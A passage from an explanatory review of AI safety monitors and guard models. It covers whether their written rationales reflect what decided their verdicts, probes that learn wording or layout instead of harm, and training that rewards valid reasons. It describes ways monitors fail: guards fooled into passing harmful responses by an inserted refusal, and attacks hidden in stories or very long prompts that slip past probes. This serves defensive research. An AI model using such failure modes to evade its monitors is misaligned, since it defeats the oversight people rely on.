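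### Guard models that don't write reasoning

A guard model may not need written reasoning, even if such reasoning can change an answer. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples. The version that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict had an average F1 score of 81.35, and the version that gave only the verdict scored 81.42.

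Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the text in a single pass and writes nothing.

| Guard | Writes reasoning | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, 395 million parameters | no | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | yes | 82.05 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | yes | 82.50 |

LeanGuard needs about a hundredth as much computation as GuardReasoner-1B. When Na set the thresholds so that each guard flagged 1% of harmless cases, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, compared with 10.1% for GuardReasoner-1B.

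These scores show that a guard can do well on standard benchmarks without written reasoning, but not that the reasoning has no effect on the verdict when a guard does write it. The guard may still base its verdict on that reasoning, in which case a mistake in the reasoning could make the verdict wrong.

Na tested the reasoning guard more directly by having it write new reasoning for the same inputs. The majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. A probe of the guard's activations also gave nearly the same score early in the reasoning as at the verdict. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is usually fixed before the reasoning starts.

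The stable verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem that the verdict doesn't depend on the stated reasoning. Every new version of the reasoning might mention that the post contains a home address, and then the verdict would stay the same even if it depended entirely on that observation. Testers could instead insert a false statement into the reasoning, as Hao and colleagues did, and check whether the verdict changes to match. The probe's result is stronger evidence, but a judge that leans towards one verdict early might still change it after further reasoning.

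LeanGuard avoids unfaithful rationales by not giving any, but it could still rely on a shortcut, such as the link between refusals and harmless labels in the training data it shares with GuardReasoner. Na suggests that a developer could add a rationale after the verdict when someone requests one. This would take little compute, but the rationale couldn't have influenced the verdict, and it would have to come from another model, which might agree with the verdict for different reasons.

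The benchmarks also mostly involve judging whether something is harmful, which requires less reasoning than applying a long policy with exceptions. Na expects written reasoning to help more with complicated rules. In the test with deleted rules, Qwen3-4B did better when it reasoned first, which fits this expectation.

### Better verdicts with worse rationales

A guard can become more accurate while its rationales become less reliable. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, tested guards that judge images combined with text. They split each rationale into single claims about the image and had a model check whether the image supported each one. These are the results for three ways of using the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on one dataset:

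| Method | Accuracy | Claims that the image supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning directly from the image and text | 69.3% | 80.6% |
| MIND, which adds further steps of analysis | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepEyes, which can inspect parts of the image | 82.8% | 74.1% |

A developer who chose by accuracy would pick DeepEyes and get more invented details than with the simplest method. Being able to look more closely at the image evidently didn't ensure that the rationale described it correctly.

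Wang and colleagues also examined rationales whose claims about the image were all correct. In some of these, the guard correctly flagged a harmful post but misidentified the target of the harm, much as the misfiling monitor cites the wrong rule. *ConsisGuard* (2026) likewise argues that a guard's rationale must both support the verdict and apply the policy correctly.

These tests measure whether a rationale is true, not whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what decided the verdict. If a guard mistakes a phone for a gun and flags the image, the rationale "a man is holding a gun" is false but may be faithful. Conversely, the shortcut monitor's rationale is unfaithful even though every claim in it is true.

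### How people read rationales

Developers often provide a monitor's rationales so that people can check its work. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each saw an image with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a step, introducing a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

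| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) than with noticing an error (−0.45). Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read intact reasoning (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23). Confident wording made people less likely to report errors (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording) but had almost no effect on their trust.

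These correlations don't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless. Every participant answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have lowered their later ratings. They were also judging moral questions without a written policy, and a trained moderator with the forum's rules might check more carefully.

Omissions are a particular concern because they are also common in unaltered reasoning. When GPT-5.2 checked explanations from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them. An unmentioned cue is even harder to spot than an omitted step, because the shortcut monitor's rationale has no gap in its argument that a careful reader can notice.

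### Using rationales to choose what to test

A rationale can still help researchers choose which reasons to test. Qwen3-235B's rationales mentioned both dates and ethnicity, and the researchers had to swap the labels to find out that dates, but apparently not ethnicity, affected its verdicts.

Guard models can make such tests easier by naming specific evidence. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, which writes the strongest arguments that a prompt is safe and that it is unsafe, compares them, and then gives a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", ARBITER also lists the words or phrases it relied on, which a tester can remove to see whether the verdict changes. Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER's verdicts depend on the phrases it lists. They add that developers of other reasoning guards generally haven't tested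 whether the guards' explanations are faithful.

Comparing the rationales for two nearly identical cases can reveal more than reading either one alone. Claude Sonnet 4 gave two accounts of the same applicant's debts, and each sounds reasonable. Comparing them shows that something other than the debts must have changed the decision, although neither account identifies religion as the cause.

When a rationale leaves out the deciding factor, testers have to find candidate factors another way. Arcuschin and colleagues showed a language model 30 inputs from each task, without the tested model's responses, and asked which features might affect the decisions. Testing the suggestions confirmed biases that earlier researchers had found by hand, such as those based on gender and race, and uncovered new ones, such as those based on Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. On the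 forum, a language model that read a few dozen posts might well suggest anger at landlords as a factor, and a tester could then remove that anger from the tenant's post.

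## Evidence from inside the model

The tenant's anger never appears in the shortcut monitor's rationale, but it changes the verdict, so it must affect what happens inside the monitor. A tester who can run the monitor and inspect its activations can therefore look for the cause there instead of relying on the rationale. This also works for guard models that return only a label.

### Reading and intervening

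A tester can read a monitor's activations by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the post from them, such as whether it contains an address. If the probe does well on new posts, the property is decodable from the activations, but the monitor may not use it. For example, the shortcut monitor quotes the address in its rationale, so its activations must contain information about the address and a probe would probably find it, even though the verdict depends on the anger.

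To establish what caused a verdict, the tester has to change the activations or remove part of the network while keeping the post the same. If removing information about the address leaves the flag in place but removing information about anger clears it, the anger caused the flag.

Interventions can mislead too. Removing part of a network can damage abilities unrelated to the cue, so the tester should check that the monitor still works on ordinary posts and that removing a random part of the same size has less effect. If the verdict doesn't change, the monitor may still rely on the cue, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

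Na's probe predicted a guard's verdict early in its reasoning, but it only read activations. The Qwen3Guard experiment changed the model's activations by adding a direction for explicit wording, so its result is stronger evidence about what causes the verdict.

### Finding the components behind the refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues, who made guards pass harmful responses by inserting refusals, also looked for the parts of each guard responsible. The layers of a guard model contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which process each token separately. The researchers gave every head and neuron a gate that could be on or off, and left the guard's own parameters unchanged. They set the gates in five steps:

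1. They collected 300 cases in which the guard flagged a harmful response but passed it after they added a refusal at the start.
2. They added 75 genuine refusals and 75 other responses, along with the guard's original outputs, so that the procedure would preserve normal behaviour.
3. They split the guard into a part to keep and a part to discard, with each head and neuron in exactly one of them.
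4. They adjusted the split until the kept part reproduced the guard's correct outputs and the discarded part reproduced its mistakes.
5. They permanently switched off the discarded part.

The procedure minimises

loss = 10 × (error of the kept part) + (error of the discarded part) + 10 × (share of components discarded),

where each error measures how far a part's outputs are from the outputs it should reproduce. The last term keeps the discarded part small. It ended up containing between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

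The researchers did this for seven guards, leaving out the two that refusals had barely affected. These are the results on WildGuardTest with a refusal at the start of the response:

| Guard model | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 72.0% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 11.7% | 74.1% | 76.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 8.5% | 75.5% | 78.0% |
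| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 0.4% | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 0.4% | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 81.2% | 82.3% |

The average failure rate for refusals at the start of a response, the only position the procedure had used, fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The average also fell for refusals in the middle (from 7.66% to 2.28%) and at the end (from 12.17% to 2.82%), so the same components seem to contribute to the error wherever the refusal appears. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used to set the gates, the rate for refusals at the start fell from 17.00% to 4.00%.

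For the five guards that also label refusals, F1 for refusal labelling changed by at most 2.11 points. A developer can apparently remove most of the shortcut without destroying a guard's ability to recognise refusals. However, the share of genuine refusals that WildGuard-7B recognised fell from 98% to 93%.

### What the component study leaves open

Some of the improvement may have come from guards becoming more likely to flag any response. Judging by the F1 and recall scores, Llama Guard 3 1B's false alarms on the test set's 1,406 harmless responses rose from about 79 to 168, and Llama Guard 3 8B's from about 37 to 90. A guard that flags more readily will keep more of its flags whatever sentence a tester inserts. Average F1 fell by only 0.3 points despite the extra false alarms, because the guards also caught more harmful responses.

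This explanation doesn't work for the two Qwen3Guard models, whose failures almost disappeared even though their false alarms rose by fewer than ten each. For the other guards, repeating the test with neutral sentences would show how much of the improvement is specific to refusals, but Feng and colleagues report those controls only for the unaltered guards. They also don't report the effect of removing the same number of components at random.

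Nobody knows what the discarded components compute. When the procedure could discard only attention heads from WildGuard-7B, the failure rate fell to 16.0%. Discarding only neurons reduced it to zero, but recall fell from 67% to 30% and F1 from 76% to 42%. The successful version discarded 0.5% of the heads and 8.6% of the neurons together, so the shortcut doesn't seem to be in one simple place.

After the intervention, the most failures remained in the two GuardReasoner models. Some of these may be ordinary instability, since neutral sentences reversed about 5% to 6% of the models' verdicts before the intervention. These models also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and a refusal might influence the verdict through that reasoning in ways the procedure didn't capture.

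### Probes that learned the wording

When an activation probe is itself the monitor, the question becomes whether its score follows the harm or a shortcut in the training data.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of seven language models to distinguish malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they caught at most 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of malicious prompts that these probes weren't trained on. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from its training datasets but caught 0.5% of HarmBench.

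To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers trained new probes on HarmBench and other malicious datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of those prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o also reworded these harmless prompts to produce a second set. A probe that detects harm should classify both sets as harmless.

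| Model whose activations the probe reads | Accuracy, original HarmBench prompts | Accuracy, harmless versions | Accuracy, harmless versions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probe on Llama flagged 79% of the harmless versions, but only 2% after GPT-4o rephrased them. Individual words mattered too, since probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words.

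The high scores on familiar data required very little understanding. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the text was usually more than 95% accurate. Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to process the text, reached 94% to 98%.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were malicious, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, a model may work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked. The probes were given activations from prompts without that question, so the information may not have been there in an easily readable form.

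Wang and colleagues also describe pattern learning as inherent to probing, which goes further than their evidence. Each probe learned from one source of malicious prompts and one source of ordinary ones, so it could tell them apart by recognising the source alone. The researchers didn't try adding the harmless rewrites to the training data. The collapse on new datasets may overstate the problem, because a threshold that suits one dataset can be badly placed for another even if the probe still ranks prompts fairly well. A misplaced threshold is less likely to explain the results on the rewrites, which came from datasets the probes had trained on.

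### Training data that separates the cue from the label

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user chats. Benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with multiple-choice answers, so a probe could learn the layout instead. Devbunova tested what happens when the training data no longer lets a probe succeed by using layout.

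Devbunova varied separately whether a prompt was a test and whether it was laid out like one. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions, and the openings of conversations from a dialogue benchmark served as tests without the usual layout. One probe trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and chats. The other trained on all four kinds of prompt, so the layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

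| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User chats | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The prompts in the first two columns are tests, and those in the last two are not. The probe trained in the usual way had learned to detect the layout, and its errors were almost exactly those expected as a result. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect on the probe. Training on paired data fixed both errors.

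This is strong evidence that the new probe no longer relies on layout, but weak evidence that it detects evaluation awareness. The probe was trained and tested on the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise each source. It identifies all the conversational items, which is suspicious because the opening line of a conversation may contain nothing that reveals a test. The probe is probably using something else about that dataset. The study covers only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

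For the forum, paired training data would include similar numbers of angry and calm posts, both with and without addresses. A probe could no longer score well by detecting anger, but it might still flag a shop's address unless the developers also varied the type of address.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

If a model works out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked, a developer could ask it just before reading its activations. David and Fomin (2026) tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate* by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so that the model's answer to the user doesn't change.

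They used 13 datasets and always tested the probe on one it hadn't been trained on. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, compared with adding nothing.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

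Classifying the input as A or B worked about as well as classifying it as malicious or benign, although the model had no definition of A or B. A developer who saw only the last row would naturally assume that naming the criterion had made the probe detect malice. Naming it did help the probe catch more attacks when the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms, but David and Fomin describe that measurement as noisy.

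The wording still had some effect. Neither grammar nor length has anything to do with malice, but on Llama, asking for a classification by grammar raised AUROC by 2.0 points, while asking for one by length lowered it by 1.6.

David and Fomin argue that the probe's gain can't come from trigger words, because the A/B instruction contains none. This rules out trigger words in the instruction, but the probe could still react to those in the user's message. They claim only that the format makes the scores transfer better to new datasets, not that their probes detect real harmfulness.

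Their results also suggest that probes with more varied training don't typically collapse the way Wang and colleagues' probes did. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe without any added text had an AUROC of about 0.81 on HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught 29% or 7.5% of HarmBench, depending on the training data. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but an AUROC of 0.81 is well above chance.

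### Probes that hold up on new data

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to keep shortcuts out of their training data. Their probes use Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o's first training examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also used a word-counting classifier to find and remove examples whose labels could be guessed from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

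The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets from other sources, and used about a millionth of the computation of a comparable language-model monitor. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter and a stronger monitor to check what they flag.

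The precautions didn't remove every shortcut. The probe flagged a message about someone who had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It also missed some dangerous requests that used humour or ethical-sounding language. These examples come from about 100 prompts that the researchers wrote to challenge the probe, so they don't show how often it makes such mistakes.

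The AUROC may also be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o labelled the training and test data, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although people largely agreed with its labels. The researchers also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, but a monitor in use would have to classify them.

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. A probe that reacts only to the subject of hacking would flag these questions. The table compares three of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts and classified them.

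| Monitor | Attack-like harmless questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 11.4% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 6.0% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Probe, highest-scoring short passage | 6.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
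| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The probe that scores short passages caught 91% of short attacks and flagged only 7% of the attack-like questions, so it must be using more than the topic. The training data included similar harmless questions selected by security experts, which serve much the same purpose as Devbunova's pairing. But the attacks and harmless questions weren't matched versions of each other, so other differences could still help the probe tell them apart.

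The averaging probe fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the score, not because the probe relies on a shortcut. A harmful request can raise the score of its own tokens, but hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code bring the average back down. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this but makes false alarms far more likely, because a long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by mistake. The misses on attacks hidden in stories look more like dependence on wording, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many of these attacks.

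Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also found that letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Rules made from internal concepts

A single probe returns one score and no reason. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, instead trained a detector for 23 named concepts, including threats, taxation, and telling someone to click a link. Their system combines these concepts into written rules. The rule for phishing, for example, is

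creates content AND (tells someone to click OR tells someone to provide something OR involves personal information).

To train the detector, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write several hundred sentences for each concept. They told the monitored model to think about the concept while revising each sentence, and recorded the outputs of its attention heads. They then trained a small network on these recordings to recognise each concept. In use, the network checks every token the model writes, and a rule fires once all its required concepts have appeared. Normally, they can appear anywhere in the conversation.

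On conversations about nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL's rules averaged 96% balanced accuracy, with almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about related subjects. A classifier that learned the nine kinds of misuse directly from activations averaged 92%, with a 7% false alarm rate. Developers can also edit the rules without retraining the detector, as long as it already detects the concepts they need.

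GAVEL's explanation faithfully identifies the detections that triggered a rule, because an ordinary program applies the rule to the detected concepts. If GAVEL reports that the phishing rule fired because of content creation and an instruction to click, those detections did produce the verdict. But the detector may have been wrong that the model was writing an instruction to click.

### Are the concept detectors valid?

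A detector called "threat" is still a probe and could have learned hostility or urgency instead. In the forum example, a GAVEL rule might require a private person's name and an address. If the address detector had learned to recognise angry tenants instead, GAVEL would report rule 2 and behave just like the shortcut monitor.

The best evidence for the detectors comes from tests in other languages. The training sentences were in English, but the phishing rule caught 95% of cases in English, 95% in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin, which English trigger words can't explain. The low false alarm rate on related harmless conversations also suggests that the detectors respond to more than a conversation's general subject.

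But these tests mostly score whole rules, and a rule can give the right verdict even if one of its detectors is wrong. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, so the detectors may have learned GPT-4.1's style. The training also contrasts threats mainly with the other concepts, not with near misses such as a person reporting a threat. Rozenfeld and colleagues could test a detector more directly by writing pairs of messages that differ only in whether the concept is present. For example, a tax office could threaten a taxpayer in one message and offer a payment plan in the other, and only the threat detector's output should change.

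GAVEL's false positive rate also varies widely. It flagged 0.8% of one set of ordinary conversations but 8.8% of another. Its rule on e-commerce scams has false positive rates of 0%, 4% and 14% in three comparisons in the paper.

Valid detectors wouldn't guarantee good rules. GAVEL's rule for tax scams requires only a threat and the subject of taxation, and the two can come from different parts of a conversation. A novelist who asks for help with a tax return and later has the model write a threatening line for a villain could set it off. The rule for election propaganda requires only content creation and electoral politics, which would also match a neutral school essay about an election. Anyone reading the rules can spot such problems, which is an advantage over a single probe.

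### Sparse autoencoders and guard models

Developers have to choose GAVEL's concepts in advance, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that nobody has specified. The autoencoder is a second network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large collection. Researchers can often describe a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

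*NExT-Guard* (2026) applies autoencoders to Qwen3Guard and uses their features as safety signals for individual tokens while a response is still being written. These signals can show which words activated an unsafe feature. To establish that the feature caused the guard's own verdict, a tester would still have to suppress it and check whether the verdict changed.

The descriptions are also uncertain. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes that most demonstrations of interpretable features involve easily identifiable patterns in text, which leaves open whether the features capture anything deeper. For a safety monitor, this is the same doubt Wang and colleagues raised about probes. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selected features for a defence without relying on their descriptions, then examined them by hand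 and found individual features "quite challenging" to interpret as explanations of the model's behaviour.

Earlier work by Fomin shows why the causal test matters. As David and Fomin describe it, classifiers of malicious prompts had an AUROC 8 to 16 points lower on unseen datasets than in ordinary testing. Fomin found that autoencoder features acting as shortcuts for particular datasets didn't causally account for this gap. A developer who removed those features without testing their causal role could still have had a monitor that failed on new data.

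## Making a valid reason a condition of the verdict

Testing a monitor's reasons doesn't change the monitor. Developers can also design the system to depend on valid reasons by rewarding them in training, requiring them in the output, or rejecting verdicts that lack them.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures rationale consistency, which is how many of the reasons people gave for a verdict also appear among an LLM judge's reasons.

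The researchers used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose the better of two responses and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete reasons, and the researchers kept the examples that had three to seven reasons. Each judge listed five reasons and then gave its verdict. Another language model scored, from 0 to 1, how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human reason. The researchers then paired the reasons one to one to get the highest total score, so a judge can't earn credit several times for one vague remark.

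rationale consistency = average of (total score of the best pairing ÷ number of human reasons)

In one example, a user asked for ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B for four reasons:

- Response A never names the game.
- It uses hashtags.
- It exceeds the limit.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 gave three of the four reasons, so it scored 75%. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised B's emojis and the heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, but didn't check whether they were.

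Over the whole dataset, o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to an AI behaving well to hide other goals, and nothing in the test suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4, but this score is hard to interpret. A judge limited to five reasons can't score above about 0.71 when the experts gave seven. Two experts might also give different reasons for the same choice. In the example, the fourth human reason counts against the preferred response, so a judge can lose credit for omitting a point that isn't needed to support its verdict. Rationale consistency measures how completely a judge covers the reasons people gave, so a judge that gives one decisive reason could still score low.

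### Rewarding the reason in training

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with two different rewards. One was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other multiplied that number by a score for the reasons:

combined reward = verdict reward × (sum of the precision at each matched reason ÷ number of human reasons)

Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict and lists three reasons. The first and third match two of the four human reasons. Precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the reward is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or about 0.42. A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0.

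| Rationale consistency | Before training | Verdict reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

With the verdict reward alone, the judges' reasons became less like people's. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to almost zero.

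On the creative writing examples, which came from other annotators and weren't part of the training, the combined reward improved rationale consistency by only 1.4 points over the untrained model. The training seems to have mostly prevented a decline on this kind of material, and much of the 12-point gain on HelpSteer3 may be specific to that dataset.

Requiring good reasons didn't make the verdicts less accurate:

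| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, safety only | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Combined | 86.7% | 93.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 93.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Combined | 87.1% | 93.6% | 82.0% |

The gains were smallest on safety, where accuracy was already high. The combined reward gives a judge more information about each example than a single right-or-wrong signal does, which may explain part of the improvement.

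The researchers also used the larger judges to train another model. On a creative writing test, that model scored 69.1% when its judge was trained with the combined reward and 62.0% when the judge was trained on verdicts alone. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error bars. The creative writing result fits Lai and colleagues' earlier finding that a model improves more when its judge gives sounder rationales.

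The main burden was preparing the data, because people had to write down their reasons. HelpSteer3 already contained these reasons, but a company with only safe and unsafe labels would have to collect them.

### Why matching people's reasons isn't enough

When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict fixes the contradiction, but this only requires both to be right, not that the reasons produce the verdict.

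Rationale consistency is therefore a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness, and a cue that the judge never mentions could still sway its verdict.

### A partial penalty for bad reasoning

The combined reward is zero for a correct verdict without a valid reason. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder penalty for AdaGuard, a guard model developed at the bank Capital One. The model returns a separate verdict for each policy it receives and can write out its reasoning first.

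During training, GPT-OSS-120B rated this reasoning. It scored how well the guard understood the input and the policy, and then how well it applied one to the other. The last part had three scores:

| Score | What earns full marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning chain | The verdict is the only conclusion that fits the reasoning | 40% |
| Deciding factor | The guard identifies what in the input decides the case and explains why | 35% |
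| Policy fidelity | The guard applies only rules that the policy states or clearly implies | 25% |

If Q is the overall rating from 1 to 5, the reward for a correct verdict is multiplied by

1 + (Q − 3) ÷ 4.

The reward for a correct verdict is therefore halved when the reasoning is worst and multiplied by 1.5 when it is best. Good reasoning never reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict, because that would reward a guard for arguing well for the wrong conclusion. It also earns no bonus if the guard would have reached the right verdict without it.

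On the forum, the shortcut monitor would get full marks for the deciding factor, because its rationale cites the address.

There is little evidence that rating the reasoning improved AdaGuard's verdicts. In one comparison, adding the rating raised F1 from 78.1 to 80.0, but it also raised the share of policies for which the guard wrote reasoning from 25% to 37%. The gain could therefore be due to more frequent reasoning rather than better reasoning. In the two versions that reasoned about almost every policy, F1 was about 80 with or without the rating.

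### What writing out the reason costs

Kazemi Rad and colleagues also report how long AdaGuard takes when it writes reasoning never, always, or only for policies it considers difficult.

| When AdaGuard writes reasoning | Average time | Average F1, six test sets | F1, unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.6 seconds | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| For difficult policies | 7.5 seconds | 90.3 | 88.2 |
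| Always | 11.6 seconds | 89.7 | 88.2 |

A developer who required written reasoning for every verdict would wait more than four times as long for a gain of 0.4 points on average, or 1.6 points on unfamiliar policies.

Reasoning also makes some verdicts wrong. During training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues had the guard judge the same policies again without reasoning. By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts on policies the guard treated as difficult, but turned about 17% from right to wrong. Some of these differences are probably random, since the guard's answers vary between runs. Even so, the small net gain doesn't show how often a required explanation makes a verdict worse.

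### Naming the broken rule in the verdict

A monitor can name a rule much faster than it can write an explanation. The guard model in *LPG* (Latent Policy Guardrail) returns either "safe" or a line such as "unsafe, policy 2". The paper calls this policy anchoring. A program can read the policy number, and a moderator can use it to look up the rule.

Before writing this line, the guard computes ten latent tokens, which are sets of activations passed from one step to the next instead of words. Four represent its analysis of the user's intent, and six represent its analysis of the policy. A larger model wrote out both analyses for the training examples, and the guard learned to compress them.

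| Guard | Accuracy, GuardSet-X | Accuracy, harder DynaBench | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.75 seconds |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.30 seconds |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0% | 59.5% | 0.23 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.38 seconds |

LPG-4B averaged 84.5% accuracy on the two benchmarks. It was about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, but took three times as long as DynaGuard-4B. Most of its lead comes from GuardSet-X, and its training included examples from that benchmark. On DynaBench, which both guards had trained on, it beat DynaGuard-8B by only 0.4 points, though with half as many parameters.

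The developers designed the format after finding that other guards kept flagging text even after the rule it broke was removed. However, these scores measure only the verdict, not whether the clause numbers are right.

The guard also writes "unsafe" before the clause number, so the number can't have influenced that word. The latent tokens might already encode a clause by then, but nobody can read them to check. In a stricter design, the guard would write only the numbers of the broken clauses, and a program would return "unsafe" if the guard listed any. The verdict would then depend on the named clauses by construction, although the guard could still pick a clause to fit a decision it had already made.

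Naming clauses may also improve the verdicts, as the developers argue, because the guard has to learn which rule applies. Their main ablations didn't test this, since they removed the latent tokens and parts of the training objective but kept the clause numbers.

### Rejecting verdicts without valid evidence

A system can also accept a verdict only if the evidence behind it passes a check. To measure what is lost this way, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, recorded each verdict before and after the check, so they could identify and count the ones it removed.

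Their system checks factual claims. A language model with 9 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5, reads up to eight passages and decides whether they support the claim, refute it, conflict, or don't contain enough information. It also records whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, with a confidence score. A program then applies four rules:

- **Matching passage:** at least one passage must point the same way as the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
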